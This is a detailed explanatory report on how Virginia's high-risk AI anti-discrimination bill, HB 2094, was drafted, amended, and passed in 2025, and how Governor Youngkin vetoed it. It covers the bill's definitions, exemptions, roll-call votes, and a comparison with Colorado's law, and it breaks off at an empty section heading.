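# How Virginia's High-Risk AI Bill, HB 2094, Passed the 2025 General Assembly

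## What HB 2094 proposed and the legislature it entered

House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, aimed to reduce discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly, passed it in February 2025 by 21 votes to 19 in the Senate and 52 to 46 in the final House vote. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's history of the bill, *HB2094* (2025).

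If Governor Youngkin had signed HB 2094, Virginia would have become the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive law on discrimination by high-risk AI, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025). The bill's patron (Virginia's word for a sponsor) was Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democratic delegate who had tried once before to pass such a law.

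### The 2024 bill and the work between sessions

Maldonado prefiled the earlier version, the Artificial Intelligence Developer Act, on 9 January 2024 as *House Bill No. 747* (2024). On 5 February, the House Committee on Communications, Technology and Innovation postponed the bill to 2025 by voice vote, along with a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text (LegiScan, *VA HB747*).

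That substitute for *House Bill No. 747* (2024) already had the main elements of HB 2094: documentation from developers, risk policies and impact assessments from deployers, enforcement by the Attorney General, and the same penalties. But it applied to systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, a phrase it did not define. It told deployers to avoid "any risk" of reasonably foreseeable discrimination, a much stricter standard than reasonable care. It gave businesses no period to fix a violation, and it gave people no right to an explanation or an appeal when a system had helped to reject them.

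HB 747 spent the rest of 2024 before the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a panel of delegates and senators that studies technology bills between sessions. Maldonado was one of four members of its AI subcommittee. *Artificial Intelligence* (Palissery, 2024), a report for the commission, suggested that the Assembly consider risk-based rules for private businesses that would leave spell checkers and spam filters unregulated but place riskier systems under human oversight. The report also cited the official estimate that enforcing HB 747 would cost $559,708 a year, for two attorneys, an investigator and a paralegal.

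The subcommittee heard in September that organisations often could not tell whether a software package contained AI, and that keeping an inventory of it would be a burden. The Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024) lists the changes Maldonado announced on 7 October: a clearer duty of care for developers, a presumption in favour of businesses that complied, a right to cure violations, and external audits. HB 2094 included most of these, but it placed the duty of care on deployers and distributors and dropped the external audits.

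On 3 December the full commission endorsed the bill "in concept". According to the Virginia Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *JCOTS Bills*, this label meant that the draft was still being actively modified, so the members approved the bill's general approach, not the text that Maldonado filed five weeks later.

### Whom the bill covered

Maldonado prefiled the new bill on 7 January 2025. Nearly every duty in the introduced text, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), depends on the definition of a high-risk AI system. This is an AI system specifically intended to make a consequential decision autonomously, or to be a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one with a material legal, or similarly significant, effect on whether a consumer gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms: release from incarceration or supervision, education,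 employment, financial or lending services, health care, housing, insurance, or legal services.

HB 2094 targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and is based on age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" extends the definition to unequal results that nobody intended, provided they are unlawful.

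The duties fell mainly on developers, which build or substantially modify high-risk systems, and deployers, which use them to make consequential decisions. The introduced text also had lighter rules for integrators, which build an AI system into other software and sell the product, and for distributors, which put someone else's system on the market. A distributor with reason to think a system broke the rules had to withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

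The bill's definition of a "person" excluded government bodies, so they could not be deployers. A parole board that used high-risk AI would therefore have had no duties under the bill, even though parole came first on its list of consequential decisions. A separate bill by Senator Lashrecse Aird dealt with AI in public bodies.

### What developers and deployers had to do

Before supplying a high-risk system, a developer had to give the deployer a statement of the system's intended uses, along with supporting documents. These described the system's known limitations and foreseeable discrimination risks, how the developer had tested it and reduced those risks, how the developer had checked the training data for bias, and how a person should use and monitor the system. The deployer had to receive enough information to complete an impact assessment. The developer had 90 days to update its disclosures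 after a substantial modification, and did not have to reveal trade secrets. Developers of high-risk systems that generate synthetic audio, images or video also had to mark the output so that consumers could detect it.

Deployers would have had the heavier obligations, starting with a duty to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that met its other obligations would have received a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care, so the Attorney General would have had to prove otherwise in court.

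The bill required deployers to have a risk management policy and program at least as stringent as a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The program also had to be reasonable for the deployer's size and the cost of running it. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and again within 90 days of any significant update. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, performance measures, known limits, and monitoring after launch, along with any foreseeable discrimination risk and the steps taken against it. Deployers had to keep the assessment for three years but did not have to publish it or file it with the state. The Attorney General could demand it in an investigation, but it would remain exempt from Virginia's freedom of information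 law.

Under HB 2094, a deployer that used a high-risk system to interact with a consumer would also have had to disclose the system's purpose and nature, the decision at stake and contact information. If the decision went against the consumer, the deployer would have had to give the principal reasons, including how far the system had contributed and what data it had used, and let the consumer correct wrong personal data and appeal. The bill required the appeal to allow human review where technically feasible, unless an appeal would harm the consumer, for example by causing a dangerous delay.

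The word "interact" is a weak point because a credit model that runs in the background does not obviously interact with anybody, so a lender could have argued that it owed no notice. HB 747's substitute had instead tied notice to the decision itself.

### Exemptions and enforcement

The exemptions took up more than two of the bill's eight pages. The definition of a high-risk system excluded software for narrow procedural tasks or for preparing for an assessment, along with 17 named technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, and anti-fraud tools without facial recognition. It also excluded chatbots that give consumers information or referrals, provided they were subject to a policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

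The bill also made exceptions for certain industries. It treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their regulators examined them under equivalent AI rules. It exempted insurers supervised by the State Corporation Commission where existing rules on unfair discrimination or AI applied to them. Health care businesses covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA were exempt when a provider had to act on the AI's recommendation or when the system did administrative work. Systems that a federal agency had approved or cleared were also exempt. Any business that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

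Only the Attorney General could enforce the act, and consumers could not sue under it. The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if the violation was willful, plus legal fees. The text did not make clear what counted as one violation. A lender that failed to explain its decisions to 500 refused applicants might have faced a maximum penalty of $1,000 if the failure counted as one violation, or $500,000 if it counted as 500.

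Before suing, the Attorney General had to work out with the business whether it could cure the violation. If it could, the bill provided that the Attorney General "may" allow 45 days to do so, after weighing factors such as the number of violations and the likelihood of public injury. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* called the cure period discretionary. A business that found its own violation through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) had firmer protection. It had a defence in court if it fixed the problem, reported it within 45 days and otherwise complied. These provisions were to take effect on 1 July 2026.

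### A recruiter and a ranking

Suppose an employer gets 200 applications for a job. Software from an outside vendor scores and ranks them, and a recruiter looks at the ranking and picks ten people to interview. Employment is on the list of consequential decisions, so at first sight the vendor is a developer, the employer is a deployer and the duties above apply.

The bill's definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context, which raised doubt about whether it covered job applicants. The exclusion remained in the passed bill, but the law firm Ogletree Deakins, which analysed that version, thought applicants were ostensibly still covered because the definition of a consequential decision mentioned employment. That is probably right, since the mention of employment would otherwise have almost no effect.

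The main difficulty is that a recruiter makes the pick, so the software does not decide autonomously and the bill reaches it only if its ranking is a "substantial factor" in the decision. A substantial factor had to be generated by an AI system, be able to alter the outcome, and be the principal basis for the decision. The ranking easily meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what the recruiter does, because the bill defined "principal basis" as basing a decision on an output without (i) "review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" by a human or (ii) "meaningful consideration" by one.

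If the software rejects 190 applicants without human review, the bill plainly covers the employer. If the recruiter reads the applications, treats the ranking as one input and sometimes overrules it, the ranking is not the principal basis for the decision. The system then falls outside the bill, and the employer does not have to complete an impact assessment, explain the decision or offer an appeal, even if the ranking is biased and affected the outcome.

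Now suppose the recruiter glances at the list for two minutes and invites the top ten. A human was involved but hardly gave the matter meaningful consideration, so whether the bill covers the employer depends on how its "or" is read. In everyday English, coffee "without milk or sugar" has neither, and on that reading any human involvement, even one click, takes the system outside the bill. But the numbered clauses can also be read as alternatives, in which case a lack of meaningful consideration is enough by itself and the employer is covered.

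The usual rule of interpretation, that every phrase should have some effect, does not settle the question, because meaningful consideration by a human is already a kind of human involvement. The phrase about meaningful consideration is redundant if both must be missing, and the phrase about review is redundant if the absence of either is enough. The bill also did not define "meaningful". A court would have had to choose between the two readings. Under the permissive one, which requires both to be missing, an employer could have avoided every duty by having a person nominally sign off.

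The definition depended on what a system was "specifically intended" to do but did not specify whose intention counted, so the vendor could market its product as an aid to recruiters, however its customers used it. The vendor could also argue that ranking was a preparatory task.

The principal basis test was already in the bill Maldonado prefiled, so it was not a concession that opponents won during the session. It replaced the undefined term "controlling factor" in HB 747's substitute.

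### The comparison with Colorado

HB 2094's definition of an AI system follows the one in Colorado's 2024 AI Act almost word for word, except that Colorado's covers any "machine-based" system and Virginia's covers only those that use machine learning. Faegre Drinker, in *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025), judged the passed bill friendlier to industry than Colorado's act, with a narrower definition of high-risk systems. Greenberg Traurig also found the bill narrower overall.

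The Colorado act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal and replacement on 14 May 2026, before its amended start date of 30 June (Byte Back, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the "high-risk" category and covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, which expressly includes influence by ranking or scoring. It counts job applicants as consumers. It also defines meaningful human review as review by someone who has training and the authority to override the system's output, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to that output. Although the new law is narrower than its predecessor in most ways, it would still cover the recruiter's ranking in cases where HB 2094 would not have.

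The duties in the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act begin on 1 January 2027. The state was still taking comments on draft rules at a hearing on 26 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded by asking for at least twelve more months. On 20 November, in *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline.

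### A short session and thin majorities

Virginia's legislature meets for a short session in odd-numbered years. The 2025 session ran from 8 January to 22 February, so both chambers had 46 days to act on the bill.

A House bill goes first to a committee, which usually has a subcommittee review it. The committee can report the bill to the floor, rewrite it with a substitute or let it die. If the bill would cost the state money, the Appropriations Committee considers it too. On the floor, a bill gets three readings. Members decide on amendments at the second, clerks write the adopted ones into the text to make the engrossed bill, and the chamber votes on passage at the third. The Senate then repeats the process. If senators change the text, the bill returns to the House for a concurrence vote on their changes. The text both chambers pass, called the enrolled bill, goes to the governor, who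 can sign it, veto it or send it back with proposed amendments.

HB 2094 started in a sympathetic committee, the same one that had put off HB 747. The committee had 12 Democrats and 10 Republicans, according to BillTrack50's *Virginia House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee*. Maldonado was a member, and the chair, C.E. Cliff Hayes, also chaired the joint commission that had endorsed the bill in concept.

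Once the bill left committee, Democrats had almost no votes to spare. They held the House 51 to 49 and the Senate 21 to 19. If every member voted and all Republicans opposed the bill, one Democratic defection would produce a tie in either chamber. A tie would defeat the bill in the House, while in the Senate the lieutenant governor, Winsome Earle-Sears, a Republican, would cast the deciding vote. Governor Youngkin, also a Republican, could veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber. With full attendance, that meant 67 delegates, 16 more than the Democrats had, and 27 senators, six more than they had.

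## How the House amended and passed the bill

HB 2094 passed the House eight days after a 20-day wait in committee. It went to the Committee on Communications, Technology and Innovation on 7 January but did not reach that committee's Communications subcommittee until 23 January. That left little time before the crossover deadline. MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* (2025) noted in the week of the vote that 4 February was the last day for a bill to pass the chamber where it started.

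### Two votes on 27 January

The subcommittee, under Delegate Jackie Glass, took up the bill on 27 January. Thierer's *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025) urged members to reject it, while the Transparency Coalition supported it in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 01/27/2025 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2025). The subcommittee voted 6 to 4 to recommend the bill with a substitute. The full committee agreed the same day by 12 to 10, according to VPAP. That vote matches the committee's party split.

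The committee also voted 12 to 10 that day for HB 2046, a bill on high-risk AI in public bodies. It had passed the subcommittee 5 to 4 with one abstention, according to VPAP (2025). Since that bill was about government agencies, the burden on private business was probably not the only issue dividing members.

### What the substitute tightened

The substitute printed on 27 January brought back external audits and a duty of care for developers, two ideas from the list Maldonado had announced in October 2024. The introduced text had no duty of care for developers, but the substitute held them to the same standard as deployers. A developer that met the documentation rules would have received a rebuttable presumption that it had taken the required care.

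A deployer would no longer have gained its own presumption of care just by meeting its other obligations. An independent third party would also have had to complete bias and governance audits of the system. The developer would have had to retain one of the qualified auditors on a list published by the Attorney General.

The developer had to hire the auditor even though the deployer needed the audit, so "developer" may have been a slip for "deployer". As written, an employer could have met every obligation and still lost the presumption because its software vendor had not hired an auditor. Going without an audit was not itself a violation, but the employer would have gone to court without the presumption. The Attorney General's first list of approved auditors was also due by 1 July 2026, the day the act was to take effect, so deployers might have had no approved auditor before their duties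 began.

The substitute would have required deployers to tell consumers more about the systems used in decisions about them. The introduced bill required a plain-language description of the system but specified little of its content. Under the substitute, the deployer had to explain which personal characteristics the system measured, how it measured them, why they were relevant to the decision and what part humans played. The notice also had to link to a public web page describing the system's logic, the key parameters behind its output, the type and source of its data, and the results of the latest impact assessment, which deployers could have kept private under the introduced bill.

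It is hard to say how much deployers would have revealed on these pages. The substitute let them withhold trade secrets, information that could create a security risk, and other confidential or proprietary information, but they had to disclose that they were withholding something and explain their basis. A lender could therefore have published a general account of its credit model while withholding the most important parameters.

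The amended bill also set stricter deadlines. It gave deployers three business days to send a consumer their decision, where the introduced bill had set no limit. It required them to complete a new impact assessment before a significant update became available, instead of within 90 days afterwards, and to include an analysis of the system's validity and reliability. Deployers also had to keep their assessment records, including the raw data from any tests for disparate impact (unequal outcomes between groups), for as long as they used the system and for three years after that.

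### What the substitute relaxed

The substitute also narrowed the bill's reach, partly through small changes to definitions. The introduced bill covered decisions that affected the "cost or terms" of a loan as well as whether somebody got one. The substitute deleted those words and left only "provision or denial". A finance company that approved two people for the same loan but used AI to set a higher interest rate for one of them could then have argued that its pricing model was not a high-risk system. A landlord who used AI to set rents could have made the same argument. The substitute changed "employment" to "access to employment", which suggests hiring more than pay or promotion.

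The substitute made it much easier for banks to qualify for an exemption. The introduced bill had exempted a bank only if its regulator's AI rules were equivalent to the bill's and required the bank to audit its systems regularly for compliance with anti-discrimination law and reduce any discrimination risk. The substitute dropped these conditions and exempted any bank whose regulator had published guidance or regulations on high-risk AI, however weak. It also extended the exemption to mortgage lenders and savings institutions. The drafters seem to have cut the conditions in a hurry, because the sentence that contained them now breaks off after the words "and such guidance or regulations".

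The new telehealth exemption was also broad. It applied to any developer or deployer that "facilitates or engages in" telehealth services, whatever its AI system did. Read literally, it would have let a medical group that offered video consultations use AI to screen job applicants without any duties under the bill. The exemption for autonomous vehicle technology probably mattered much less, since self-driving cars are not normally used to decide who gets a job or a loan.

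The substitute removed distributors and their duties from the bill. It kept the rules for integrators but postponed them to 1 September 2026, two months after the rest of the act was to take effect. An integrator that substantially modified a high-risk system would have taken on a developer's duties for its own changes, and the original developer would not have been responsible for those changes.

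The substitute required a deployer's risk management program only to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, rather than at least as stringent as one. But it also made the standard stricter by deleting the language that took account of the deployer's size and the program's cost, which a small business might have relied on.

The committee did not change the principal basis test, so the audits, the web page and the three-day deadline would not have applied to an employer whose recruiter read the applications and sometimes overrode the software.

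The substitute added an instruction that courts read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly. This might have helped with the less clear case of the recruiter who glances at a ranking for two minutes, because it would have given a court some reason to decide that a lack of meaningful consideration was enough to bring the employer under the bill. The employer could have replied that "principal basis" was part of a definition, not a protection or an exemption.

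### Appropriations and the cost of enforcement

The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which wrote its own substitute and reported the bill by 12 votes to 10 on 31 January.

The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget issued fiscal impact statements on 22 January, before any committee had voted, and on 6 February, two days after the House passed the bill. The February *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) gave the Attorney General's estimate of $425,475 a year for at least two assistant attorneys general and one senior paralegal or investigator. That was $134,233, or about 24%, less than the estimate for HB 747, which had counted an investigator and a paralegal separately.

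The spending would not start until the fiscal year beginning on 1 July 2026, so the Assembly did not have to amend the current budget. Civil penalties would not have directly offset the cost, since the bill sent them to the Literary Fund, which supports public schools. But a court could have ordered a business that broke the law to pay the state's legal fees.

### Two substitutes on the floor

On 3 February the House took up the bill for its second reading, set it aside and returned to it later that day. It then rejected the technology committee's substitute and adopted the one from Appropriations. This was almost certainly routine, because the House could adopt only one substitute and the Appropriations version came later. VPAP gives no vote count for either step. There is no sign that the second substitute was hostile to the bill, since Maldonado offered amendments to it, the House accepted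 them, and she voted for the result.

Plural's *HB 2094* (2025) lists the Appropriations substitute, two amendment documents from Maldonado and the engrossed bill. Neither Plural's list nor VPAP's history shows which text removed a given provision, but comparing earlier and later versions of the bill narrows the possibilities. The Virginia General Assembly's draft for a Senate committee on 12 February lacks the audits, the public web page, the three-day deadline and the rules for integrators.

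The substitute of 27 January included the integrator rules, but MultiState reported in the week of the House vote that later versions no longer mentioned integrators. Either the Appropriations Committee or Maldonado's floor amendments must therefore have removed the rules.

The House could have removed the other three provisions at the same stage, or they could have lasted until the Senate draft. The fiscal statement of 6 February slightly suggests that the audits were removed early, because it does not mention choosing auditors each year, a task the first substitute would have given to the Attorney General. But the statement is short, and the task may have seemed too minor to list.

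Provisions that appear in both the first substitute and the Senate draft very probably passed the House. These include the narrower definition of a consequential decision, the exemptions for telehealth and autonomous vehicles, and a developer duty of care, which MultiState also described as part of the bill. Distributors appear in neither text. The unfinished sentence about banks was still in the text on 12 February.

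Digital Policy Alert's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act including testing requirements* (2025) describes the version the House passed as requiring developers to carry out red-teaming. This is probably a mistake, because in both the first substitute and the Senate draft, red-teaming matters only for the defence open to businesses that fix their own violations.

### The vote on 4 February

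The House passed the engrossed bill on 4 February by 51 votes to 47. Two members did not vote, and the roll call in FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) does not name them. *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law, But Will the Governor Approve?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips, described the vote as narrow and along party lines. That means all 51 Democrats voted for the bill, 47 Republicans voted against it, and the other two Republicans did not vote.

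With those two votes missing and only 47 against, the bill would still have passed, 50 to 48, if one Democrat had changed sides, but not if two had.

Maldonado was the only patron named on the bill printed on 7 January. FastDemocracy lists 20 other delegates as co-sponsors, none of them Republican, and all 20 voted yes on 4 February. If the looser rules for banks and the telehealth exemption were meant to attract Republican support, they had won no Republican votes by then.

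MultiState was tracking 17 similar bills in 10 states at the time, and Maldonado was on the steering committee of a multistate working group on AI. MultiState quoted her that week calling for "guardrails and frameworks that are flexible and breathable" so that regulation would not stifle innovation. She also said people should understand how companies use their data, including data that ends up in training sets without their knowledge. HB 2094 did little about that second concern, but HB 2250, another bill before the Communications subcommittee on 27 January, dealt with transparency about training data.

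The Senate received HB 2094 on 5 February, 17 days before the session was due to end, and referred it to the Committee on General Laws and Technology.

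## How the Senate rewrote the bill and sent it to the governor

The Senate spent two weeks on HB 2094. Its Committee on General Laws and Technology replaced the text on 12 February, the Finance and Appropriations Committee approved the new version on 14 February, and the full Senate passed it on 19 February, three days before the session ended.

### The committee votes

The Senate General Laws and Technology Committee, which had nine Democrats and six Republicans, reported the bill by 9 votes to 3, with three abstentions. Open States' *Vote on HB 2094* (2025) lists the abstainers as two Democrats, Mamie Locke and Aaron Rouse, and one Republican, Christopher Head. Neither that roll call nor VPAP's history of the bill includes reasons for the abstentions.

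Two Republicans, Bryce Reeves and Christie New Craig, voted yes, although no Republican had supported the bill on the House floor eight days earlier. The bill would have passed 9 to 6 even if all three abstainers had voted no. Without Reeves and Craig, it would have had only seven yes votes on the 15-member committee, and Locke and Rouse could have defeated it by joining the Republicans.

Locke, Rouse and Head more likely abstained on 12 February because they were undecided, or had doubts but did not want to vote no, than because of personal conflicts of interest. All three later voted on the bill, although its text did not change that week. Locke voted for it in Finance and Appropriations two days later, and on the floor Locke and Rouse voted yes while Head voted no.

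Finance and Appropriations reported the bill without amending it. According to Open States, nine Democrats voted yes, four Republicans voted no, and Scott Surovell, a Democrat, and Mark Obenshain, a Republican, did not vote. Five senators sat on both committees, and two of them changed position within 48 hours. Locke went from abstaining to voting yes, and Reeves went from voting yes to voting no.

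### A 39–0 vote and a 21–19 vote

On 17 February the Senate voted 39 to 0 to suspend its rules and dispense with the reading of HB 2094 that the state constitution requires at that stage. This procedural vote is easy to mistake for near-unanimous support because FastDemocracy shows it alongside the votes on passage. All 18 Republicans who voted yes that day voted against the bill on 19 February. The remaining Republican, Travis Hackworth, missed the procedural vote and also opposed the bill.

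The Senate put off the bill on 17 and 18 February. On 19 February it adopted the General Laws and Technology substitute and passed the bill 21 to 19. Every Democrat voted yes, and every Republican, including Reeves and Craig, voted no.

### What disappeared from the text

The House later accepted the Senate substitute unchanged, making it the final bill. The enrolled text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), has the same wording on duties, notices, appeals and exemptions as the draft that went before the Senate committee on 12 February.

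This comparison sets that final text against the House committee's substitute of 27 January, not the engrossed text that the House passed on 4 February. Delegates amended the bill between those dates, so the House may have made some of these changes before the Senate received it.

The Senate removed the independent audits, so a deployer could again earn the presumption of reasonable care just by meeting its own obligations. This was fairer to deployers, but it meant nobody outside the business had to test a system for bias.

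The final bill also dropped the public web page. Instead, it required each deployer to make available a statement summarising how it managed foreseeable risks of discrimination, which a lender could probably have done in a few general paragraphs. The notice to consumers kept the details about the system that the January substitute had added, but a deployer had to give it only to people it used the system to interact with. Without the web page, researchers and journalists could not have looked up the same information.

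The sentence that set out this notice also contained an error. It required the deployer to disclose that "the deployer" was interacting with an AI system, when the drafters must have meant the consumer.

The final bill replaced the three-day deadline for sending people their decisions with a duty to send them "without undue delay", a phrase it did not define. A flexible standard makes some sense for a bill that covered both apartment applications and university admissions, which move at very different speeds. But consumers would have found it hard to tell when a deployer was late, and the Attorney General would have had to argue the point case by case.

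The Senate did not restore the rules for integrators, which the House had removed. An integrator that substantially modified a high-risk system would still have counted as a developer. If several developers had contributed to a system, each would have been responsible only for its own part. But a company that added someone else's unmodified hiring model to its software could have argued that it had no duties under the bill, because it had neither developed the model nor used it to make a decision.

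### Narrower duties and rights

The final bill gave both developers and deployers a duty of care, but the developer's duty covered only risks of discrimination "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of the system. If a landlord chose tenants with software sold for ranking job applicants, and the software disadvantaged disabled tenants, the landlord might have breached its duty. The software company probably would not have, because it never intended or agreed to that use.

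The developer's documents had to cover more than its duty of care did. They had to describe what the developer had done about risks from any "reasonably foreseeable deployment", and how people should not use the system. If the software company could foresee that landlords would adopt its product, its documents would have had to address that use, even though the company was not responsible for what the landlords did.

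The limit on explanations and appeals would have mattered more to the public. The introduced bill gave people an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal whenever a decision went against them. The final bill gave them these rights only if the decision also drew on personal data "beyond information that the consumer provided directly to the deployer".

An employer whose software rejected 190 of 200 applicants without human review would not have owed them an explanation or an appeal if the software scored only their application forms and CVs. If it also used background checks from an outside company, the employer would have owed all 190 both.

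The limit is reasonable for the right to correct data, because people can check what they wrote themselves but may never see an error in a file that a data broker sold to a lender. The limit is much harder to justify for explanations and appeals, because software can discriminate using only what an applicant supplied. A CV can reveal someone's age through a graduation date or suggest their ethnicity through their name. The employer would still have had to complete an impact assessment and take reasonable care, but rejected applicants would have had little way to find out about any discrimination.

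It is also unclear how the limit would have applied to data that the software produced. If a system scored an applicant's confidence from a recorded interview, the employer would have said that everything came from the applicant, who had provided the recording. The applicant could have replied that the score was new personal data, and the instruction to read consumer protections broadly would have supported that reply.

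The final text also protected businesses by presuming that a high-risk system met the bill's related requirements if it conformed to the federal AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, "or parts thereof". This provision appeared three times, covering developers' duties, risk management programs and impact assessments. The bill did not define how much of a framework counted as "parts". It called the presumption about the duty of care "rebuttable" but did not use that word here, so a business could have argued that the Attorney General was not allowed to challenge its compliance. A court would probably have rejected so strong a reading, but the drafters could have ruled it out by adding "rebuttable" to this provision too.

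### Banks, insurers and mortgage lenders

Banks kept the broad exemption that the House committee had given them in January, which also covered their affiliates, subsidiaries and service providers. Read literally, it applied to the whole institution, not just its lending, so a bank that used AI to screen job applicants would not have had to follow the hiring rules.

The exemption for banks breaks off after the words "and such guidance or regulations", and it stayed that way through two Senate committees and two floor votes. The exemption for insurers uses the same words but completes them with a condition that the guidance or regulations "aid in the prevention and mitigation of algorithmic discrimination". A court might have read a similar condition into the bank exemption, but it could just as easily have ignored the unfinished phrase.

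Insurers could avoid that condition because the bill exempted those supervised under existing rules on unfair discrimination, even if no rules about AI applied to them. The exemption also covered systems that other companies built for insurers to use in their business. Although insurance stayed on the list of consequential decisions, the bill would therefore have covered very few insurance decisions.

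The exemption for federally approved systems also covered those approved or developed by a body that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises, such as Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. These two companies buy a large share of American home loans. A lender that used an AI underwriting tool from either company would have had no duties under the bill for that tool.

A clause in the general exemptions could have caused a broader dispute. It provided that the act did not restrict a business's ability to supply a product that a consumer had specifically requested, or to take steps at a consumer's request before entering into a contract. Almost every application for a loan or an apartment fits that description. A lender who claimed the exemption on that basis would probably have lost, because that reading would have left the act with almost nothing to regulate. The lender would also have had to prove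 that it qualified, and courts had to read exemptions narrowly.

The bill's last clause preserved people's existing rights to sue under other laws, according to the copy in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025). A rejected job applicant could not have sued under HB 2094, but an employer could not have used compliance with it to block an ordinary discrimination suit.

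### The House accepts the Senate's version

The bill returned to the House on 20 February. That was the last day for sending bills to conference, where members of both chambers negotiate a common text, according to the Virginia Legislative Information System's *Senate Calendar* (2025). If delegates had rejected the Senate's substitute, the two chambers would have had only the rest of that day to start negotiations. The House accepted the substitute by 52 votes to 46.

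Delegates voted 52 to 46 to approve the text that went to the governor, but accounts of the bill often omit this concurrence vote. Many give the final House vote as 51 to 47, which was the result on 4 February, when delegates voted on their own version. WilmerHale, for example, dates the bill's passage in the House to 4 February, the day of that first vote.

N. Baxter Ennis, a Republican, is the only member whose vote differs between the two roll calls on FastDemocracy. Ennis voted no on 4 February and yes on 20 February, casting the only Republican vote for the bill on the floor of either chamber. Neither FastDemocracy nor VPAP records an explanation or a correction. Ennis may have preferred the Senate's version, which dropped the audits and the web page, or may have voted yes by mistake. The bill would still have passed, 51 to 47, if Ennis had voted no again.

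### The governor's deadline

Clerks enrolled the bill on 7 March, 15 days after the concurrence vote. The Speaker of the House signed it that day, and the President of the Senate signed it on 10 March. It reached Governor Youngkin on 11 March, and he had until 11:59 p.m. on 24 March to act on it.

Virginia's constitution gives the governor 30 days from adjournment to act on bills that arrive after the session. The Virginia House of Delegates' *2025 Session Information* gives 22 February as the last day of the session, so the deadline was 24 March. The bill reached Youngkin 17 days after adjournment, which left him 13 days to act.

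The governor had to act to stop the bill, because any bill he had not acted on by the deadline would automatically become law, according to the Fredericksburg Chamber (2025), a local business group.

Youngkin could return the bill with amendments, one of the choices listed in Baker Botts' *Virginia Legislature Passes First AI Bill of 2025* (2025). He recommended changes to 160 bills that year, including an AI bill, HB 1642, which barred basing decisions about bail, sentencing, parole and similar matters solely on an AI tool's recommendation. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), his amendments to HB 1642 clarified the language about the human decision-maker and removed a provision that left the use of such tools open to legal challenge. HB 1642 covered parole decisions, which HB 2094 listed but could not regulate because it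 did not apply to government bodies.

### Why an override was out of reach

The final text won the votes of 52 delegates and 21 senators. With full attendance, supporters would have been 15 votes short in the House and six short in the Senate of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If only the 98 delegates who voted on 20 February had attended, the House threshold would have been 66, and supporters would still have been 14 votes short.

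Absences could have lowered the threshold, but the number needed was unrealistic. For 52 votes to make up two-thirds of the House, 22 of the other 48 delegates would have had to be absent, as would nine of the 19 opponents in the Senate. An override therefore required many Republicans to vote against a Republican governor on a bill that had received one Republican vote on the floor.

### The veto and the 2026 session

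Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, one of 157 vetoes that year. *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2025), by Williams Mullen, puts the number of bills passed at 917, which means 17% were vetoed. The share is 19% if the Fredericksburg Chamber's count of 822 is used instead.

The Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025) rejected the bill mainly on economic grounds. Youngkin called it a "burdensome" framework that would drive away jobs and investment, and argued that it would be hardest on small firms and startups without large legal departments. The final bill gives this last objection some support, because it had no exemption for small businesses and made a company's size relevant only to the Attorney General's decision on whether to allow time to fix a violation.

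Youngkin also argued that existing laws already protected consumers from discrimination. This is partly true, since HB 2094 covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. But the bill would have added duties to look for discrimination beforehand and to explain some decisions afterwards. Youngkin also cited Executive Order 30, his 2024 order on AI, but it governed the state's executive branch, not private employers or lenders.

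The House sustained the veto on 2 April. An override needed both chambers, so this ended the bill. VPAP gives no count for the vote.

In the 2026 session, Virginia lawmakers passed a few AI measures, including one on an AI safety advisory board, according to Cardinal News (2026). The House technology committee postponed several others, among them Maldonado's bill on companion chatbots, after President Trump threatened in December 2025 to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous AI laws". Hayes, who still chaired the committee, said that Virginia had more than $800 million of that money at stake and could not risk losing it.

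## What industry, consumer groups and supporters asked for

Business groups and consumer advocates both opposed HB 2094. Business groups thought it would burden companies with paperwork to prevent discrimination that was already illegal, while consumer advocates thought most companies could avoid its requirements altogether. Its supporters included the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, and two telecommunications interests that backed the amended version in the Senate.

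### The case from existing law

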